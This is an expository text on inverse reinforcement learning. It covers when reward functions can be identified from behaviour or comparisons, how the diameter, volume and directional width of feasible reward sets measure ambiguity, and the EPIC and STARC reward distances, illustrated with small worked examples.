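Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, this anchor action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. If the anchor a_s has reward 0 in state s, the formula becomes

v(s) = γE[v(s′) | s, a_s] − α log π(a_s | s),

which has a unique solution for v and so determines every other reward. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, setting the reward for choosing A to 0 gives v = −log(0.12)/(1 − 0.9) = 21.2 in both states and a reward of 1.99 for choosing B.

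Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true as long as the agent stays in the same environment, where every policy has a fitting reward with the anchor at zero and no observation can contradict the assumption. But if the true rewards are the 11, 1, −10 and 0 above, an agent in B that stopped caring about the future would compare 1 with −10 and stay more than 99.99 per cent of the time, whereas the anchored reward predicts 88 per cent.

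Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the current state. The formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

α log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = γ(E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b]).

The difference in how often the agent takes two actions now measures the difference in value between the states they lead to. The restriction can also be tested, because most policies don't satisfy any such set of equations. Cao and colleagues show that, when a solution exists, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if no non-constant function v has the same expected next value under every action in each state.

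For deterministic transitions, two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some common state. The condition holds, and the reward is identified up to a constant, if these links connect all the states, directly or through other states. A and B are linked because the agent can always choose between them. But someone who spends each day at one of two offices and each evening at one of two cafés never chooses between an office and a café, so no link connects the offices to the cafés. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of both offices and subtracting 10 from that of both cafés changes no choice, because the 9 gained at the office exactly offsets the discounted loss at the café that follows.

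These conditions still apply to more elaborate algorithms. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's and builds a reward from the classifier's score. Kang shows that at the ideal end point of training, under deterministic transitions, the score equals log π(a | s), which the observer could have estimated by counting the expert's actions in each state. Splitting the score into a reward and a shaping term requires the reward to depend only on the state and the environment to be suitably connected.

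Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features similarly narrows the set of rewards that fit. As Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning True Objectives*, the rewards that remain are those in the original feasible set that are also weighted sums of the features. If no weighting of the features produces a constant reward, even the additive constant may be fixed. In the two-state world, a single feature that is 1 on arrival in B and 0 otherwise leaves one reward, θ = 1.99. Using this feature assumes that arriving in A is worth nothing, and the data then determine the value of arriving in B. If the features cannot express any reward in the original feasible set, no reward fits, so something in the model is wrong.

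### An expert with a deadline

So far the agent has never had to stop. If it has a fixed number of decisions left and its reward does not change over time, its behaviour near the end gives new information about the reward, because its last choice depends only on immediate rewards. An agent in A with the reward of 11 for moving to B would pick B more than 99.99 per cent of the time on its last move, while one with r_B = 2 and r_A = 0 would pick it 88 per cent of the time. The two rewards can now be told apart despite shaping, because the potential of the final state is left over when the episode ends.

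Kim, Shiragur and colleagues define weak and strong identifiability. A model is weakly identifiable if the observer can recover the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant for each starting state. It is strongly identifiable if the observer can recover the reward of every state-action pair, up to one constant. They prove that deterministic environments with one starting state are always weakly identifiable under the maximum-entropy model. Without discounting and with α = 1, the log of the ratio between two trajectories' probabilities is the difference between their total rewards.

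Recovering individual rewards from totals is a linear algebra problem. Suppose the agent starts in A and makes two decisions. The table shows how many times each possible trajectory uses each move.

| Trajectory | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No row is a linear combination of the others, so the matrix has full rank. Two decisions are therefore enough here for the four totals to determine the four rewards, up to the usual constant.

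For larger environments in which the agent can get from any move to any other, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues give a condition that is easier to check. Given weak identifiability and a long enough horizon, the model is strongly identifiable exactly when the lengths of all cycles share no common divisor above 1. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet this condition. They suggest that a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences should design the maze so that the mouse can stand still. The example of the person who alternates between offices and cafés does not meet the condition because every cycle has even length, and a longer horizon does not change this.

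Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and a known final reward. Their rank condition requires different action sequences to lead to sufficiently different expected amounts of time in each state. Checking it directly means listing every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues avoid this by writing the formula for the reward at every time step as one system of linear equations in r and v, then computing which changes to r leave the system satisfied. If only constants do, the model is strongly identifiable. The test runs in polynomial time.

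One experiment used a 5 by 5 grid with a horizon of 15 steps, where each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place. The reward was strongly identifiable from any starting cell. Without the chance of staying in place, it was not, because the agent then alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard, and the reward can be changed as in the office and café example without changing the expert's behaviour.

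### Preferring simple rewards

If the reward may change over time, the deadline no longer helps identify it. The formula then has a separate free number for every state at every time step, so a changing reward can explain any noisy policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay respond by choosing the simplest reward that fits, under two definitions of simple.

One definition selects the reward that changes the fewest times. The algorithm for finding it works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward, constant over time, can explain the policy. This provably finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. The other definition assumes that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features, so the matrix with those rewards as its columns has low rank. Minimising rank exactly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular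 values, a standard convex substitute.

In a 5 by 5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward, the first method recovered every change when given the exact policy, averaged over ten random rewards. When given sampled trajectories instead, it found all five changes with 8 million trajectories, 3.5 on average with 1 million, and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, a simpler reward is enough to explain the observed trajectories, so the method tends to miss changes.

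To test the second method, they learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two altered grids. In a grid with barriers, the learned reward's average log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for the better of two earlier methods. In a grid where some cells trapped the agent, the corresponding scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.278. These are good results, but the true reward in this test was a mixture of two features, as the method assumes. Nothing in the expert's policy shows that its reward is simple. The same applies to other rules for choosing a representative, such as the least-squares rule in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

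### A finite set of preferences

The same model of noise applies to comparisons between outcomes. A person picks the higher-scoring outcome with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where Δ = θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) is the difference in score and the temperature τ plays the same role as α. With unlimited repetitions of each comparison, the observer learns this probability and hence Δ/τ. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, which give only the order, but that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

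With a finite number of comparisons, the observer has to define the feasible set differently. Every weight vector gives every possible set of answers some probability, so no reward is strictly ruled out. The usual measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood,

L(θ) = Σ_i log(1 + exp(−Δ_i/τ)),

and Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, who use it to compare ordinary and reweighted losses, take the feasible set to be all θ with L(θ) ≤ η for some threshold η. The zero reward has a loss of log 2 on each pair, so with N pairs it belongs to the set only if η is at least N log 2. A pair that θ ranks wrongly costs more than log 2 = 0.69. If η is below that, every reward in the set ranks every pair correctly, and if η is higher, some rewards in the set may get a pair wrong.

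If the set is nonempty, it is unbounded whenever the pairs are separable, meaning that there is a direction u in which no score difference is negative and at least one is positive. Moving along u from any θ in the set never lowers a score difference, so the loss never rises and every point along the way stays in the set. If u makes every difference positive, the loss along u tends to zero, so the set is nonempty and unbounded for every positive η.

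The dispatcher's two comparisons, with feature differences (2, 1) and (−1, −3), are separable. With τ = 1 and η = 0.1, the weights (2.9, −1) have a loss of 0.65 and do not fit, but multiplying them by 30 reduces the loss to 0.05, so the scaled weights fit. As with a fixed margin, every trade-off strictly inside the wedge fits if the weight vector is long enough.

Now suppose the pairs are not separable and their feature differences span the space of weights. Then in every direction some pair has a negative score difference. Over all directions of length 1, the worst of these differences is always −m or lower for some positive m. A weight vector of length ‖θ‖ therefore has a loss of at least log(1 + exp(m‖θ‖/τ)), which is more than m‖θ‖/τ. Any θ in the set must satisfy

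‖θ‖ ≤ ητ/m,

so the set is bounded.

Inconsistent answers can produce this situation. Suppose the dispatcher judges each pair of routes ten times and repeats the earlier choice nine times for the first pair and eight times for the second. The best-fitting score differences are log 9 = 2.20 and log 4 = 1.39, which give weights of about (1.60, −0.99), or 1.6 litres per parcel. The reversals limit the scale of the weights, which perfectly consistent answers could not do. Here m = 1, so with η = 10 no weight vector in the set is longer than 10. The zero reward has a loss of 20 log 2 = 13.9, which excludes it from the set.

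The differences must also span the space for the set to be bounded. If no two routes in the data differ in driving time, the weight on driving time can take any value without affecting the loss. Patel and colleagues use a linear reward on a language model's internal representation of a text, which can have hundreds or thousands of features. With fewer pairs than features, the differences cannot span the space, so the set is unbounded for any threshold that leaves it non-empty.

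## How do diameter, volume and directional width measure the ambiguity?

The dispatcher's two answers left a wedge of reward weights in which a parcel is worth between 0.5 and 3 litres of fuel. With two features, the wedge's angle, 45 degrees, is enough to describe its size. With more features, a feasible set can be long in one direction and thin in another, and no single number captures both. Researchers therefore use several measures, and the same data can sharply reduce one without changing another.

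### Three definitions

Let F be the feasible set of reward weights. Its diameter is the largest distance between two members,

diam(F) = sup {‖θ − θ′‖ : θ and θ′ in F},

where sup, the supremum, is the maximum or, if there is no maximum, the value that the distances approach. The diameter is a worst case. If an observer picks any reward in F and the true reward is also in F, the two are at most diam(F) apart. The distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, although Skalse and Abate define the diameter for any distance between rewards.

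An observer can reduce the largest possible error by reporting the centre of the smallest ball that contains F. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that with Euclidean distance this error is then between 50 and 71 per cent of the diameter of F.

The volume of F is usually given as a share of some bounded region B, such as all weight vectors of length at most 1:

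share(F) = vol(F ∩ B) / vol(B).

This is the chance that weights drawn uniformly at random from B would fit the data.

The directional width needs a direction u, a vector of length 1, and measures how much u·θ can vary:

width_u(F) = sup u·θ − inf u·θ, with θ ranging over F.

If u picks out a single weight, the width is the uncertainty about that weight. If u points along the difference between the features of two outcomes, the width is the uncertainty about how much better one outcome scores than the other, up to a constant factor. Lazzati and Metelli take the direction from a pair of policies, which gives a range for the difference between their returns. Reporting the two ends of the range as well as the width is useful because ranges of 0.1 to 0.4 and −0.15 to 0.15 have the same width, but all the fitting rewards rank the two outcomes the same way only in the first.

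The diameter is the largest directional width, because u·(θ − θ′) is at most ‖θ − θ′‖ for any two members of F, with equality when u points from θ′ to θ. A small diameter also forces a small volume. With d features, a set of diameter D fills at most (D/2)^d of the unit ball, because a ball has the largest volume of any set with the same diameter. But a set with almost no volume can still have a large diameter if it is long and thin.

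### Narrowing a wedge in the unit disk

Suppose there are two features and the weight vector has length at most 1, so the candidates fill the unit disk. The observer first learns that neither weight is negative, then that θ₁ ≥ θ₂, and finally that θ₂ ≥ θ₁/2.

| Constraints so far | Share of the disk | Diameter | Width along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ ≥ 0 and θ₂ ≥ 0 | 25% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| also θ₁ ≥ θ₂ | 12.5% | 1 | 0.71 |
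| also θ₂ ≥ θ₁/2 | 5.1% | 1 | 0.32 |

Each feasible set is a slice of the disk. The slices have angles of 90, 45 and 18.4 degrees, and dividing each angle by 360 gives the slice's share of the disk. The width in the table is the range of (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2, which at first runs from −0.71 at (0, 1) to 0.71 at (1, 0). The second constraint raises the lower end to 0, and the third lowers the upper end to 0.32, at (0.89, 0.45).

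The diameter of the first slice is the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1), about 1.41. In the second slice, the two ends of the arc are 0.77 apart, but the set also contains the zero reward, which is at a distance of 1 from every point on the arc. No further comparison can remove the zero reward, so any slice narrower than 60 degrees has a diameter of exactly 1.

Excluding only the zero reward would not reduce the diameter, which stays at 1 because the scale of the reward is unknown. If θ fits, so does 0.001θ, and the distance between them is almost the full length of θ.

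The same thing can happen when the normalisation excludes the zero reward. Kim and colleagues make rewards sum to 1, but the constant reward still always fits. Suppose the true reward in the two-state world is 0.5 for each of the two moves into B and 0 for the other two. This reward is 0.5 away from the constant reward of 0.25, so the diameter can never fall below 0.5.

### How the normalisation changes the numbers

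One remedy is to require weights of length exactly 1, which puts the candidates on the unit circle. The feasible sets become arcs with diameters of 1.41, 0.77 and 0.32. The diameter now falls with every constraint because the scale is fixed. The shares do not change, since each arc covers the same fraction of the circle as its slice does of the disk.

However, an arc is not convex, because the midpoint between two weight vectors on the circle lies inside the circle and so is not a candidate. This makes it harder to optimise over the set. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) instead requires the weights to sum to 1, which keeps the sides of the set flat and gives diameters of 1.41, 0.71 and 0.24 in the example.

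Requiring the weights to sum to 1 works badly for the dispatcher, because fuel has a negative weight. If a parcel is worth exactly one litre, the weights are a positive multiple of (1, −1), so they sum to 0 and can't be rescaled to sum to 1. If a parcel is worth less than a litre, the weights have a negative sum, so making them sum to 1 means multiplying them by a negative number, which reverses the dispatcher's preferences.

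The observer could instead fix the fuel weight at −1, so that the parcel weight is the value of a parcel in litres, or fix the parcel weight at 1 and express the value of a litre in parcels. Suppose the dispatcher now reveals that a parcel is worth at least one litre.

| Normalisation | Range before | Range after | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a parcel in litres | 0.5 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 20% |
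| Cost of a litre in parcels | 0.33 to 2 | 0.33 to 1 | 60% |
| Angle of the wedge | 45° | 26.6° | 41% |

The answer is the same in all three rows, so a claim that some data removed 60 per cent of the ambiguity is hard to interpret without the normalisation.

The wedge's share of the disk also depends on the units. The dispatcher's original wedge fills 12.5 per cent of the unit disk when fuel is recorded in litres. In decilitres, a parcel is worth between 5 and 30 decilitres of fuel, the wedge's angle shrinks to 9.4 degrees and its share falls to 2.6 per cent. The share changes because new units stretch the space of weights, and the wedge with it, while the disk stays round. A common precaution is to scale each feature to a similar spread before measuring, though this is also a convention.

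The size of a feasible set also depends on which answers the observer receives. Skalse and Abate therefore define an upper diameter, which is the largest diameter that any data from the source could produce, and a lower diameter, which is the smallest. On the unit circle, the dispatcher's two answers left an arc with a diameter of 0.77. If the dispatcher had answered the second question the other way, the wedge would have been 135 degrees wide, with a diameter of 1.85. These are the lower and upper diameters for this pair of questions, and an observer can compute both before asking.

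Skalse and Abate warn that diameters do not capture the whole structure of the ambiguity. Suppose one source determines θ₁ exactly and leaves θ₂ uncertain by 1, while another determines θ₂ exactly and leaves θ₁ uncertain by 0.1. The second source has the smaller diameter, but someone who only needs θ₁ should use the first.

### Sets without area and sets without end

For the noisy agent that chose B 88 per cent of the time, if α is known and the reward depends only on the state of arrival, the feasible set is the line r_B − r_A ≈ 1.99. The line is infinitely long, so its diameter is infinite. Its area is zero, so someone who measured only volume would wrongly conclude that the observer had identified the reward.

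The directional width resolves the conflict by measuring the ambiguity in each direction separately. The width is zero in the direction of the gap r_B − r_A, which is perpendicular to the line, and infinite along the line, where both rewards rise together. It is also infinite for r_B alone, because r_B depends on the unknown level that both rewards share, and only a direction exactly perpendicular to the line avoids that level.

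Limiting both rewards to between −10 and 10 makes the diameter finite but not very informative, because the line is 25.5 long inside a square whose diagonal is 28.3. Setting r_A to 0 leaves a single point, for which all three measures are zero.

Unbounded sets are common. Without a limit on the length of the weights, each of the three slices above would be a wedge with infinite area, diameter and width in every direction, so these measures would not show any effect of the new constraints. The same is true with a fixed margin and, when the preferences are separable, with a threshold on the loss.

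An infinite width can still be useful because it is specific to a direction. If no two routes in the data differ in driving time, the diameter and the width along the driving-time weight are both infinite. The widths along the parcel and fuel weights may still be finite, so the observer can tell that the next comparison should involve routes with different driving times.

### A smaller set never scores higher, but it may not score lower

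New data usually remove some rewards and add none. Let F′ be what remains of F, and suppose that F′ is not empty and that the normalisation has not changed. None of the three measures can then increase:

- **Diameter:** every pair of points in F′ is also a pair in F, so the supremum over F′ cannot be larger.
- **Width:** for the same reason, the largest value of u·θ over F′ is no higher than over F, and the smallest is no lower.
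- **Volume:** F consists of F′ and the part removed, which do not overlap, so vol(F) = vol(F′) + vol(removed part), and the last term is not negative.

Mathematicians call such measures monotone. It is tempting to conclude that removing something must make the measures fall, but it need not.

Suppose two weights x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the feasible set is the unit square. If new data exclude every point with x − y > 1/2, the square loses a triangle of area 1/8 at the corner (1, 0).

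| Measure | Whole square | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 | 7/8 |
| Diameter | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Width along x | 1 | 1 |
| Width along (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

The cut removes one diagonal of the square, but the other, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is just as long and remains, so the diameter is unchanged. Those two points also keep the width along x at 1. An observer has learned something about the difference between the weights but nothing about x alone.

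For closed and bounded sets, the diameter falls only if the cut removes at least one point from every pair of points that are farthest apart. The width in a given direction falls only if the cut removes all the points at one of the set's two extremes in that direction. A finite volume falls whenever the removed part has positive volume, but an infinite volume may stay infinite even after a large cut. The volume does not fall if the data exclude only a boundary, as when r_B ≥ r_A becomes r_B > r_A, or if the set was already flat and so had zero volume.

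Papers differ in how carefully they distinguish a strict decrease in these measures from no increase. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that a full ranking of policies leaves no more volume than knowing only the best policy, and does not claim that it leaves less. Larian and colleagues claim that comparisons leave strictly less volume than other kinds of feedback, and they state the assumption this requires, that the comparisons exclude a region of positive volume. Patel and colleagues infer from a strict subset that all three measures strictly decrease, but the square is a counterexample.

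### Computing the measures

Directional width is the easiest of the three measures to compute. If linear inequalities Aθ ≥ b describe the feasible set, the observer finds the width in direction u by solving two linear programs, one that maximises u·θ and one that minimises it, and subtracting the minimum from the maximum. Standard solvers can do this with thousands of features, and they return an "unbounded" status if the width is infinite. Both problems stay linear if each weight is also limited separately. A limit on the Euclidean length of θ makes them nonlinear, but they are still convex and tractable.

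The diameter is much harder to compute. The observer has to maximise the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ with both points in F, and distance is a convex function. Minimising a convex function is easy because every local minimum is a global one, but a search for the maximum can get stuck at a local maximum. In the square with its corner cut off, the points (0, 1) and (1/2, 0) are 1.12 apart, and moving either of them slightly within the set brings them closer together. A local search that starts there will miss the diameter of 1.41.

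The maximum always occurs at a pair of corners, but a polyhedron can have a huge number of them. A cube in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. Widths give cheap bounds instead. If w₁, …, w_d are the widths along the individual weights, then

max w_i ≤ diam(F) ≤ √(w₁² + … + w_d²),

because two members of F can differ by at most w_i in weight i. This takes 2d linear programs. For the cut square the bounds are 1 and 1.41, and the upper one happens to be exact. With many features the bounds can be far apart, by a factor of up to √d.

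A grid is enough to estimate the volume when there are two features. Larian and colleagues lay a dense grid over the unit disk, test every point against all the constraints and report the proportion that pass. With 100 points per axis, this takes 10,000 tests for two features and 10²⁰ for ten.

Random sampling estimates the feasible share of the ball without a grid. If that share is p and the observer draws N points from the ball, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the slice that fills 5.1 per cent of the disk, 10,000 draws give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. The method fails when the share is tiny, because almost every draw misses. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) attributes this to the curse of dimensionality, in which the chance of a hit falls very quickly as dimensions are added.

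Calculating the volume exactly is not a practical alternative. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) notes that even the volume of a box cut by one linear inequality is #P-hard to compute. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, and no efficient way to do that is known.

Randomised algorithms do better by breaking one tiny ratio into many moderate ones. The observer builds a chain of nested sets K₀ ⊂ K₁ ⊂ … ⊂ K_m, where K₀ is a small ball of known volume and K_m is the feasible set, and uses

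vol(K_m) = vol(K₀) × vol(K₁)/vol(K₀) × … × vol(K_m)/vol(K_{m−1}).

If no set is much larger than the one before it, a modest sample from the larger set is enough to estimate each ratio. A common way to draw that sample is hit-and-run, which starts at a point in the set, picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line through it in that direction leaves the set, and jumps to a random point between them. After enough jumps, the points are spread almost uniformly.

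According to *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025), the fastest current algorithm of this type needs on the order of d³/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, for a relative error of ε, provided the set is not too elongated. If the reward is well determined in some directions and poorly in others, the feasible set must be rescaled first. *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) reduces the computation by reusing sample points from one ratio to the next, and *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* describes PolyVest, a tool that handles dozens of dimensions. The linear rewards that Patel and colleagues fit to a language model's representations can have far more features than that.

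### Why volume is hard to read with many features

Even an exact volume can mislead. Suppose the observer knows only the sign of each weight. With two features this leaves a quarter of the disk, as in the first row of the disk example. With 20 features it leaves one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. That sounds like near-certainty, but the observer knows nothing about the relative size of any two weights, and the diameter is still 1.41. (Ten thousand random draws would very probably contain no feasible point at all, and the estimated volume would be zero.)

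This happens because volume scales with the product of the widths in all dimensions. With 100 features, reducing every width by 10 per cent multiplies the volume by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, although the observer doesn't know any weight much better than before. Halving the volume could mean that the observer knows one trade-off twice as precisely and the other 99 no better, or that the observer knows all 100 about 0.7 per cent more precisely.

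The base-2 logarithm of 1/share is easier to handle than the share itself, and it counts how many times the data have halved the set of candidates. The count is 2, 3 and 4.3 for the three slices of the disk, and 20 for the case with 20 features, each with a known sign. Dividing the count by the number of features allows rough comparisons between problems of different sizes. The result still does not show which trade-offs the data have settled, so the observer needs widths for that.

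### Volume in reward teaching, diameter in preference elicitation

Both measures are in current use, in fields with different aims. Larian and colleagues study how a teacher should choose feedback so that a learner learns a good reward. They define the learner's remaining ambiguity as the volume of the feasible cone inside the unit ball. They compute it in a grid world with two features, for budgets of 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, and average over 100 random selections for each budget and kind of feedback. Volume is easiest to compute with two features, because the cone is then a wedge and its volume depends only on the wedge's angle.

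For their larger experiments, including one with four features, they instead report constraint coverage, the fraction of the distinct inequalities obtainable from the training environments that the chosen feedback includes. Full coverage gives the smallest feasible set those environments allow, but partial coverage is a poor measure of the set's size because many inequalities are redundant. In the disk example, θ₁ ≥ θ₂ and θ₂ ≥ θ₁/2 together imply the other two inequalities, which require both weights to be non-negative. Each pair has a coverage of 50 per cent, but the first leaves 5.1 per cent of the disk, the same as all four inequalities, while the two sign constraints leave 25 per cent.

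*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* bounds the volume of the possible shortfalls of non-optimal actions instead of the volume of the rewards, so the freedom to shape the reward does not increase the measured volume.

Preference elicitation finds out what someone values by asking them to choose between options. Market researchers use it to estimate how much customers care about each attribute of a product. Wei and colleagues explain that the standard polyhedral method picks each question so that either answer cuts the feasible set roughly in half. This reduces the set's volume quickly, but nobody has proved that the set shrinks to a point, because successive cuts can be nearly parallel.

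Volume can approach zero while the diameter stays large. For example, if the starting set is the unit square and every question halves the range of x but none concerns y, the area after one, two and three answers is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The diameter is 1.12, 1.03 and 1.01, and it never falls below 1.

Wei and colleagues therefore design their questions around the diameter. With N weights that sum to 1, there are N − 1 free dimensions. Each round of their method finds the smallest ball containing the feasible set and asks N − 1 questions, whose cuts pass through the centre of the ball at right angles to one another. Whatever the answers, the remaining set fits into one of the 2^(N−1) equal pieces of the ball. They prove that such a piece fits into a new ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). If the first ball has radius r₀, then after k rounds

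diam(F) ≤ 2r₀ (1 − 1/(N − 1))^(k/2).

With three weights, each round of two questions reduces this bound by 29 per cent. With 11 weights, a round of ten questions reduces it by only 5 per cent, so halving it takes 14 rounds, or 140 questions. The bound is a worst-case guarantee. A ten-dimensional cube shrinks much faster, because ten cuts through its centre, parallel to its faces, halve its diameter. In tests with linear preferences, the method converged about as fast as the standard one.

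The guarantee assumes that people always answer consistently. It also requires finding the smallest enclosing ball, which is hard for the same reason as finding the diameter. To check that a ball contains a polyhedron, one must find the polyhedron's farthest point from the ball's centre. Wei and colleagues note that when answers are noisy, researchers often use Bayesian methods and choose questions that minimise the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix. The determinant depends on the volume of the region where the weights probably lie, so it too can become very small while one trade-off remains almost unknown.

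## When do two reward functions count as different?

A diameter is meaningful only if the distance used to compute it is, and Euclidean distance is often a poor guide to whether two rewards disagree. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, suppose the reward depends on the agent's move, so that it is a list of four numbers, for the moves A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. The true reward is 1 for any move into B and 0 for any move into A.

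| Reward | Four numbers | Euclidean distance from the true reward | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward × 100 | (0, 100, 0, 100) | 140 | same |
| Shaped, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 | (0, 10, −10, 0) | 13.5 | same |
| Penalty of 50 for leaving B | (0, 1, −50, 1) | 50 | same best policy, different order below it |
| Reversed | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | opposite |

The reversed reward is the closest of the four to the true reward. Multiplying both rewards by 0.01 would bring them within 0.02 of each other, but they would still rank the policies in opposite orders.

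Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward the same. A distance that measures how much two rewards disagree about policies should therefore be zero in exactly those cases.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for a move out of state s when the action and the next state are independent random draws from fixed distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over states. EPIC replaces R with

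C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Shaping with Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), up to a constant, so the terms that shaping adds to R cancel. With uniform draws, the true reward has m(A) = m(B) = 0.5 and becomes (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The shaped reward has m(A) = 5, m(B) = −5 and m̄ = 0. Its entry for moving from A to B becomes 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, the same as for the true reward, and the other three entries also match.

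EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some distribution of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation ignores scale, so the first two rewards in the table are at distance 0 from the true one. The reversed reward is at distance 1, the maximum. The reward with the penalty is at 0.66 because it ranks an agent that often leaves B far below one that never goes to B.

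EPIC distance is calculated without transition probabilities, so it does not depend on a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this advantage with two rewards in a 3 by 3 grid. The rewards have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour around a low-reward cell. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, while someone who tested them only in the grid without slipping could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent.

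Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance bounds the true return lost by following the other reward's optimal policy. But the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward's entries, which can be much larger than the returns at stake. Suppose B has no exit and the agent starts in A. The reward (0, 1, −50, 1) favours going to B and (1, 0, −50, 0) favours staying in A, so they rank all policies in opposite orders. Yet their EPIC distance is only 0.04, because they share a large penalty for leaving B, which is impossible. A larger penalty would bring the distance even closer to zero. Leaving the impossible move out of the coverage distribution barely helps, because the move still enters the averages m(s).

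Impossible moves also cause a practical problem because they lie outside the data used to train a learned reward, so its values for them are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points this out and proposes an alternative, DARD, which averages over next states that the environment can produce.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, built the environment into the distance more fully. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, each computed in three steps:

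1. Remove shaping and any variation across next states that averages out. One way is to fix a policy π, compute its value V(s) in each state under R, and replace the reward with c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).
2. Divide c by its length, or leave it alone if it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for instance as half the Euclidean distance, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

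The quantity c(s, a) is the gain from taking action a once instead of following π. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel here too.

If π chooses A and B with equal probability, this method gives the same four distances as EPIC in the original two-state world. The results differ once B has no exit. The two rewards that disagree about going to B are now at distance 1. The true reward and the one with a penalty for leaving B are at distance 0, because no agent can incur the penalty. Their EPIC distance is still 0.66.

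Regret usually means the true reward lost by following a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward. The STARC guarantees use a broader notion. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and suppose someone replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. The regret is the loss in true return, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. The worst case is the largest such share over all pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC distance d,

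L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂),

provided the true reward does not make all policies equally good. The positive constants L and U depend on the environment and on the choice of d, but not on the two rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees low regret. The lower bound means that a large distance is never a false alarm, because some switch that R₂ approves of would be costly.

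The reward with the penalty of 50 shows how demanding this notion of regret is. In the original world, where agents can leave B, it has the same optimal policy as the true reward, so an agent that optimises it perfectly loses nothing. But an agent that starts in A, always moves to B from there, and leaves B about 2.2 per cent of the time has a true return of 9.8 out of a possible 10. The penalty reduces its inferred return to 0, the same as that of an agent that never leaves A. Someone guided by the inferred reward would therefore be indifferent between the two agents, although replacing the first with the second would lose 98 per cent of the range of true returns. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

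The two bounds also make the distance unique up to constant factors. Suppose another distance d′ satisfies them with constants L′ and U′. Then L · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U′ · d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. Swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Skalse uses this argument to show that any two distances satisfying both bounds assign zero to the same pairs of rewards and differ by at most a constant factor on all other pairs.

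That factor can still matter in practice. If π always chooses B in the first step, the distance between the true reward and the penalized reward is 0.37 instead of 0.66. Both are valid STARC distances, so a diameter of 0.3, for example, is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which version they used.

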